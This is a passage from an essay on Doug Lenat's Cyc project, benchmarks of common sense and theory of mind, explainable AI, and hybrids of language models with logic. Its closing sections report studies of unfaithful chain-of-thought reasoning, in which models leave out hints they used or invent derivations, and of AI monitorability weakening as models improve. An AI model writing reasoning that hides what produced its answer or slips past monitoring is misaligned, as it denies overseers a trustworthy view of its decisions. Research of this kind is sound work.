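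*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how AI came to do well on the challenge. Marcus co-wrote the paper, as did two of the people who had developed the challenge with Levesque. At the challenge's only contest, in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58 percent on 60 similar pronoun questions. Most of the others used explicit knowledge, but their makers had put in only what the published examples required, and the programs did no better than chance on new ones. The first program to beat chance on the original schemas came in 2018 and scored 57.1 percent, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023). Language models reached 72.5 percent in May 2019 and 90.1 percent that November. Researchers had given them extra training on problems of this kind, but nobody had written rules about permits or demonstrators.

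A likely explanation is that writers who leave common sense unstated still depend on it whenever they choose a pronoun. A program that learns to predict enormous numbers of these choices can pick up much of the knowledge behind them.

In a 2011 email to Davis, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted that engineers would beat the challenge with "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Some items could indeed be solved by word association. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs much more often than trees. The same is true of 37 of the 273 sentences in the standard set. Other researchers attributed the high scores to lax scoring, leftover clues and leaks from training text, and found that scores dropped significantly when they corrected for these. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that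 solving the schemas is no substitute for a test of commonsense reasoning in general.

It is hard to know how much leaks matter. WinoGrande is a much larger successor whose makers kept its test answers private. *WinoWhat* (2025) found that only 1.1 percent of WinoGrande's separate validation questions had appeared online, though research on other tests suggests that even small leaks can have more effect than people expect. Flawed items can also make models look worse than they are. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) cleaned up a range of popular tests and found that, on most of the tests, bad questions and wrong answer keys accounted for most of the models' apparent errors. Even on the cleaned tests, almost every model made some mistakes.

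Lenat also considered interpreting ambiguous words a matter of common sense, and a test of this provides better evidence against memorization. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), experts checked 363 suspicious entries in the answer key and changed 211. If GPT-5.5 had memorized the old key, these changes would have lowered its score. Instead, it gained 190 points on the changed items and lost 5. A panel of models had picked out the suspicious entries, so models tended to disagree with the old key on these items, and the size of the gain is weak evidence of overall accuracy. But GPT-5.5 cannot have memorized the new answers, because they did not exist when OpenAI trained it.

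Language models therefore show that people don't have to write the rules by hand. It is still unclear whether a program that has learned common sense from text will apply it every time. In 2023, ChatGPT answered Lenat and Marcus that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play.

### Nested beliefs in language models

Psychologists call Juliet's belief about Romeo's belief a second-order belief. Researchers test models on such beliefs with stories in which characters come and go while somebody moves an object. In *Mind the Perspective*, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026) used Hi-ToM, a test whose questions go up to fourth order (where does A think B thinks C thinks D thinks the object is?). When instructed to reason step by step, GPT-5.4 answered 77.75 percent of all questions correctly, but only 60 percent of the second-order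 ones.

They then had the model reconstruct the story from one character's point of view at a time. It worked out what Elizabeth had seen and what she would still believe about the rest, then used her version to work out Isabella's, and so on. The model then only had to say where the object was in the last version. GPT-5.4 got every answer right this way, but the test stated explicitly who could see what, which is rare in real conversations.

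Many of these questions are also easier than they look. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four people who all see somebody move a cake and all know that the others saw it. Anyone who remembers where the cake went can say where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks it is. Only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions required a separate event for each layer of belief. In ExploreToM, a test from 2025, only 6.6 percent of the second-order questions checked did.

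They wrote new questions without this shortcut and gave them to four models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. When the models answered directly, they averaged 73.5 percent on first-order beliefs, 44.6 percent on second-order beliefs like Juliet's and 20 percent on fourth-order beliefs. With reasoning switched on, the fourth-order average rose to 60.5 percent. People scored 33.3 percent overall and about 9 percent on the two deepest levels, although they could not reread the stories. Failing at fourth order is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks common sense. The second-order result is more troubling, but the models were answering without reasoning first.

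When Gemma 4, a smaller model, got a fourth-order question wrong, its answer was correct for a shallower version of the question 75 percent of the time, as if it had stopped at what Amy thinks Ben thinks. It had often found a relevant event in the story but applied it to the wrong chain of beliefs.

You and colleagues got better results by splitting the work. A model listed who had seen each event and who knew that they had seen it, and a program with fixed rules worked out the nested beliefs from the list. With reasoning on, this raised fourth-order accuracy from 60.5 to 83.2 percent. On a subset of 90 questions, the program answered everything correctly when the researchers supplied accurate lists, so the remaining errors there came from the model's lists. Like Lenat's approach, the method involves writing beliefs down explicitly and reasoning over them mechanically, but the lists are far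 simpler than CycL, and a language model wrote them.

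## Explanation, trust and joining learning to logic

Lenat traced his wish for AI that explains itself to a family emergency. Around 1980, doctors diagnosed his infant daughter Nicole with meningitis and proposed frightening treatments. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he and his wife could not get a meaningful answer about the reasons for the diagnosis or the alternatives. Their friend Ted Shortliffe, a physician and computer scientist at Stanford, had built MYCIN, a program that used rules to diagnose blood infections and meningitis. They got Nicole's chart and entered her case into MYCIN, which reached the same diagnosis and recommended the same treatment, but also showed each step of its reasoning. Nicole recovered, and Lenat called the experience an epiphany.

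Lenat contrasted MYCIN with a machine learning system that recommends an operation. In his example, the system outputs "0.83" when the user asks why, and "0.831" when the user asks for more detail.

MYCIN's explanation did not change Nicole's treatment, but it let her parents stop relying blindly on authority and would have given them a chance to notice a mistake, such as a test result copied wrongly from the chart. But MYCIN was more like the target of Lenat's joke than he acknowledged. Its rules also included numbers for how strongly the evidence supported a conclusion, and its explanations had little depth. William Clancey, who tried to turn MYCIN into a teaching program, pointed out in 1983 that it had a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children but no record of the reason. It therefore could not have told a parent who asked that the drug stains growing teeth.

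Lenat wanted explanations with more layers than that. In their 2023 paper, Lenat and Marcus added that each piece of knowledge in an explanation should have a known source. They acknowledged that people seldom hold each other to this standard, but thought it was appropriate for decisions about health or money.

### From a mutation to weak bones

Lenat did not want to replace machine learning. In the abstract of his 2019 keynote, Lenat called hybrids of learning and logic "the only path I see" to AI that can explain its decisions. His favorite example was a project for the US National Library of Medicine, with the Cleveland Clinic among the partners. It worked like this:

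1. A statistical program searches patients' DNA and medical records and finds that people with a certain mutation tend to get osteoporosis early.
2. Cyc looks for a chain of 10 to 30 causes that could connect the two. The mutation alters a protein, the protein speeds up a reaction, the reaction puts more active vitamin D in the blood, and about ten steps later the body is breaking down and rebuilding bone abnormally.
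3. If the chain is right, people with the mutation should have slightly raised vitamin D.
4. Researchers go back to the patient data and check.

Lenat told Fridman that nobody should trust such a chain more than the original correlation, with two qualifications. If Cyc cannot find any chain, the correlation is probably noise. If a chain makes a prediction, a wrong prediction counts strongly against the chain, while a correct one counts somewhat in its favor.

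To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 10 percent of Cyc's chains are correct, and that vitamin D is raised in 90 percent of cases where the chain is correct and 30 percent of cases where it isn't. Finding raised vitamin D then increases the chance that a chain is correct from 10 to 25 percent, while finding normal vitamin D cuts it to under 2 percent.

Most of the evidence has to come from testing the prediction. Failing to find a chain may only mean that Cyc lacks the relevant biology, and with 30 steps available, a program can probably connect many unrelated things. Researchers who check hundreds of predictions will also see some come true by chance, so they need to test those again on new patients. Lenat described the project in his 2017 column, his keynote, the Fridman interview and the 2023 paper, but he didn't say how many correlations Cyc explained or how many of those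 held up.

### How far to trust a long argument

Lenat's caution about a 20-step chain is hard to reconcile with the keynote slide on which he credited logic with 10,000-step proofs that are still valid. Such a proof is only as reliable as its premises, and most of Cyc's premises are rules of thumb. If an argument depends on ten independent rules that each hold 99 percent of the time, all ten hold about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904).

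According to Lenat and Marcus, Cyc often produced hundred-step arguments in seconds. If a hundred independent rules each hold 99 percent of the time, they all hold only 37 percent of the time. For 10,000 independent rules to all hold 90 percent of the time, each could fail only about once in 95,000 uses.

The chance that a whole argument works can be lower than the chance that its conclusion is true, because the conclusion may be true even if the argument fails. Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc would work out that a parent watching a daughter's first step is smiling. It uses rules such as "people love their children" and "when something makes you happy, you smile." If the parent felt nothing, this argument would fail, but the parent might still smile for a camera. Some steps, such as the one from "daughter" to "child," carry no risk. But Lenat and Marcus accept the general problem. They write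 that logic can go wrong when a chain is very long and each step is only usually true, and they put "proof" in quotation marks when describing Cyc's conclusions.

Cyc's other protection was to look for arguments on both sides and prefer the more specific ones. In a hypothetical example from the paper, Fred lives in the Spanish city of Vitoria. Cyc starts from the premises that most Spaniards mainly speak Spanish at home but most residents of Vitoria mainly speak Basque, so it concludes that Fred probably speaks Basque. The premise about Vitoria is false, because most people there speak Spanish at home. Cyc's reasoning would be fine but its answer would probably be wrong. Anyone who knew the city could find the bad premise in the steps, which they couldn't do if Cyc gave only a number such as 0.83.

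### The 2023 proposals

Lenat and Marcus listed 16 abilities that a general AI should have before people trust it where mistakes are costly. The first is explanation, and four more are kinds of inference: deduction, induction, analogy and abduction, which means inferring a likely cause from an effect. Two concern expressive language. The AI must understand that "every Swede has a king" involves one king while "every Swede has a mother" involves many mothers, and it must handle nested hopes and beliefs. It should also revise its conclusions given new information, weigh arguments for and against, keep track of contexts, model what other people know, recognize the limits of its own knowledge, and follow ethical principles that everyone affected can inspect. Finally, it should be fast enough, handle language and the physical world well enough for the job, and have broad knowledge.

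The list usefully describes what people do, but it has no tests or thresholds, so it is hard to say when a system has met it. Some items look more like Cyc's methods than like things a user needs. A hospital needs a program that gets the right answer and can justify it, and may not care whether the program uses formal contexts. Lenat and Marcus acknowledged that Cyc often fell short on language, speed and breadth of knowledge.

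Other researchers have adopted the list. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) proposes to meet its requirements with a reasoning system other than Cyc. It describes Cyc's reception outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed.

Lenat and Marcus also suggested five ways to join Cyc to a language model. Cyc could challenge the model's false statements. It could generate millions or billions of commonsense statements for the model to train on. The model could translate English into Cyc's language, CycL, so that Cyc grew faster. Cyc could draw new conclusions from a conversation and pass them to the model. Finally, Cyc could supply reasons and sources, much as it had supplied causes in the genetics project.

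The translation idea was the most developed. Cycorp had asked GPT-3 to write a CycL question about whether "you" had touched a blue object in the French capital on a particular day in 2022. The result amazed the staff until they looked closely and saw that it had the date touching the object and left out "you". They still hoped that Cyc might find it easier to repair garbled CycL than to start from English. They could also start from CycL. Cyc could already use templates to turn its assertions into English, so if a model translated that English back into CycL, Cyc could compare the result with the original and correct the model's mistakes. This would provide a huge amount of practice material with known answers, although template sentences are simpler than most of what people write.

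### Had Cyc started to teach itself?

Cyc's own record is the main evidence for the logical half of the hybrid. In 1995, Lenat wrote that learning happens at the fringe of what one already knows, so his team would "prime the pump" by writing a million axioms by hand. In 2021, he told Fridman that the pump was primed and that Cyc could now help with the learning by reading, asking questions and doing experiments.

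Lenat described in detail one way for Cyc to learn without anybody writing logic. An expert tells Cyc that its answer is wrong and supplies the right one. Cyc then lists, for example, seven plausible assumptions, any of which would have led it to the right answer. The expert says that number five is true, and Cyc learns it.

If Cyc had begun to learn on its own, it should have grown faster with less human work, but the published figures show no sign of this. Lenat put the total at 24.5 million assertions in both 2018 and 2019, and Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025) put it at about 30 million. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus still wrote that people checked every assertion by hand before adding it. Lenat's counts are too inconsistent to settle the matter, but he had good reason to publicize faster growth, since he had predicted it.

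### The Cleveland Clinic figures

Lenat's best numbers come from another project with the Cleveland Clinic, which aimed to find patients for clinical studies. According to MIT Technology Review, a doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (a heart operation), and the system was supposed to return suitable patients and its reasons for choosing them.

In his 2019 slides, Lenat estimated that this would require about 120,000 new rules, and concluded that Cyc already had 99.5 percent of what it needed to know. But 120,000 is about 0.5 percent of Cyc's 24.5 million assertions, so the 99.5 percent appears to be the share of the knowledge base that already existed. That share counts every existing assertion, including those about Jedi and moose, so it doesn't measure how much of the needed knowledge Cyc had.

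A much more informative figure on the slide is that, in a typical case, about 95 percent of the assertions Cyc used dated from before 2007. In what seem to be two stages of handling a question, 1,790 of 1,879 assertions were that old in one stage and 973 of 1,020 in the other. Cyc was therefore reusing knowledge that its staff had written years earlier for other purposes, which is what Lenat had always said general knowledge was for.

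Even this doesn't show how much the old knowledge helped. Many of those assertions may have been basic ones about time or categories that any database program handles in its own way, and the slide doesn't give a figure for how often Cyc picked the right patients. The work was also not trivial, since 120,000 rules would take about ten person-years at the average pace implied by Lenat's own totals.

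### Verdicts on Cyc

Liu was the harshest judge. In his essay, an obituary for the project, he concluded that Cyc had failed and that there was no evidence of its general intelligence. He found that its known commercial uses were similar to the data and search services that companies such as IBM sell, and that it had never competed on public benchmarks.

Marcus considered Cyc "neither a success nor a failure." He thought the project had taken on the right problem but hadn't found the way to solve it, and he gave Cycorp credit for staying in business so long. Before the 2023 paper, he and Lenat had written nearly 40,000 words of a longer paper, which they never finished, about why Cyc succeeded and failed when it did.

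Wolfram wanted to try Cyc on word problems, such as how many marbles Mary has left if she starts with seven and loses three down a drain. His own system, Wolfram|Alpha, could do the arithmetic but had no information about what happens to marbles in drains. Lenat promised him access several times but never provided it, and eventually admitted he was worried Wolfram would think Cyc was "bogus." In 2015 he showed Wolfram a math education game instead, and conceded when pressed that it did not use Cyc. Wolfram still called Cyc a "magnificent experiment," but he thought the success of language models strongly suggested that common sense doesn't need deep structured logic. He was not a neutral judge, because he sells a rival way of representing knowledge.

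Former employees have disagreed about Cyc in online discussions. One, an intern for two summers, decided the approach was not working, because a single slightly wrong fact could stop a whole chain of reasoning. A programmer who wrote much of the early code left unhappy with how arbitrary the knowledge base seemed, but later came to value it again. Another, who worked there from 2016 to 2020, thought Cyc would probably not lead to human-level AI, but said that staff were still writing rules and that contracts with private companies funded the company. In 2025, Liu likewise described Cycorp as unusually stable for its size and supported by commercial work since 2016.

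Cycorp's survival shows that customers found something worth paying for, but the company's secrecy kept outsiders from learning whether that was common sense. Cyc is therefore weak evidence for Lenat's remedy, and most of the evidence for hybrids comes from systems that don't use Cyc.

### Language models and proof checkers

The clearest success for Lenat's general idea has come in mathematics, where researchers pair a language model with a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. The model writes a proof in the checker's formal language and tries again if the checker rejects it. Accepted proofs can then serve as training material without a person having to grade them.

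Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned this way, using a checker called Lean. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, and a companion program for geometry solved a fourth. Together they finished one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into formal language by hand. The translation matters because a checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the formal statement means what its author intended.

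Lenat recommended this division of labor, in which a learned system guesses and a logical one checks. It also bears out the claim on his slide, since a 10,000-step proof that passes the checker is valid. However, the gold-medal systems of 2025 wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so a model can find a proof without a checker. The checker mainly lets people trust a proof that nobody has had time to read.

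Mathematics is also where rules of thumb cause the least trouble, because its axioms have no exceptions. A proof checker cannot certify a medical diagnosis, such as meningitis in a baby, from axioms. Language models now also use other symbolic tools, such as calculators, databases and programs they write themselves. These supply exact calculations and current facts, but not the hand-written common sense that Lenat thought a hybrid would need.

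### Whether written reasoning is the real reasoning

Where there is no checker, people often have only the model's own account to go on. Modern language models give reasons when asked why, usually in better English than Cyc's. Many also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. But while Cyc's explanation is a record of the rules it used, a model's explanation is more text from the model, and is "faithful" only if it reflects what produced the answer.

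Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer but its reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25 percent of the time. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how models reason, describes models that invent a derivation to support a hinted answer, and models that make a mistake in their written reasoning and then silently correct it, so that the final answer doesn't follow from the steps shown.

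People also make up explanations. In Lenat's own story about Bill Woods, Woods's subjects made up their accounts of how they understood speech. Nicole's doctors could also have given her parents a convincing explanation that was not their real reason.

Some results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than others, although the comparison used only one kind of hint. According to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning also tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A model that can't do a long calculation in one go has to write down the intermediate results, where people can read them, but it can follow a hint without writing anything down.

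That protection weakens as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had trouble shaping their written reasoning on request, and described this as a good sign. By November, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, were less reassuring. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, they found that models better at predicting text could also solve more problems without written reasoning, and that some kinds of training could give models more control over what they wrote. They called these measures imperfect, but expected more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

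The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests leading models before release, reached a similar conclusion in December. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

A doctor can still check a model's stated reasons against a patient's chart and test results, and reject the diagnosis if the records don't support it. This check would have given Lenat and his wife most of what they wanted in 1980. But the doctor can't tell from it whether something missing from those reasons determined the answer.
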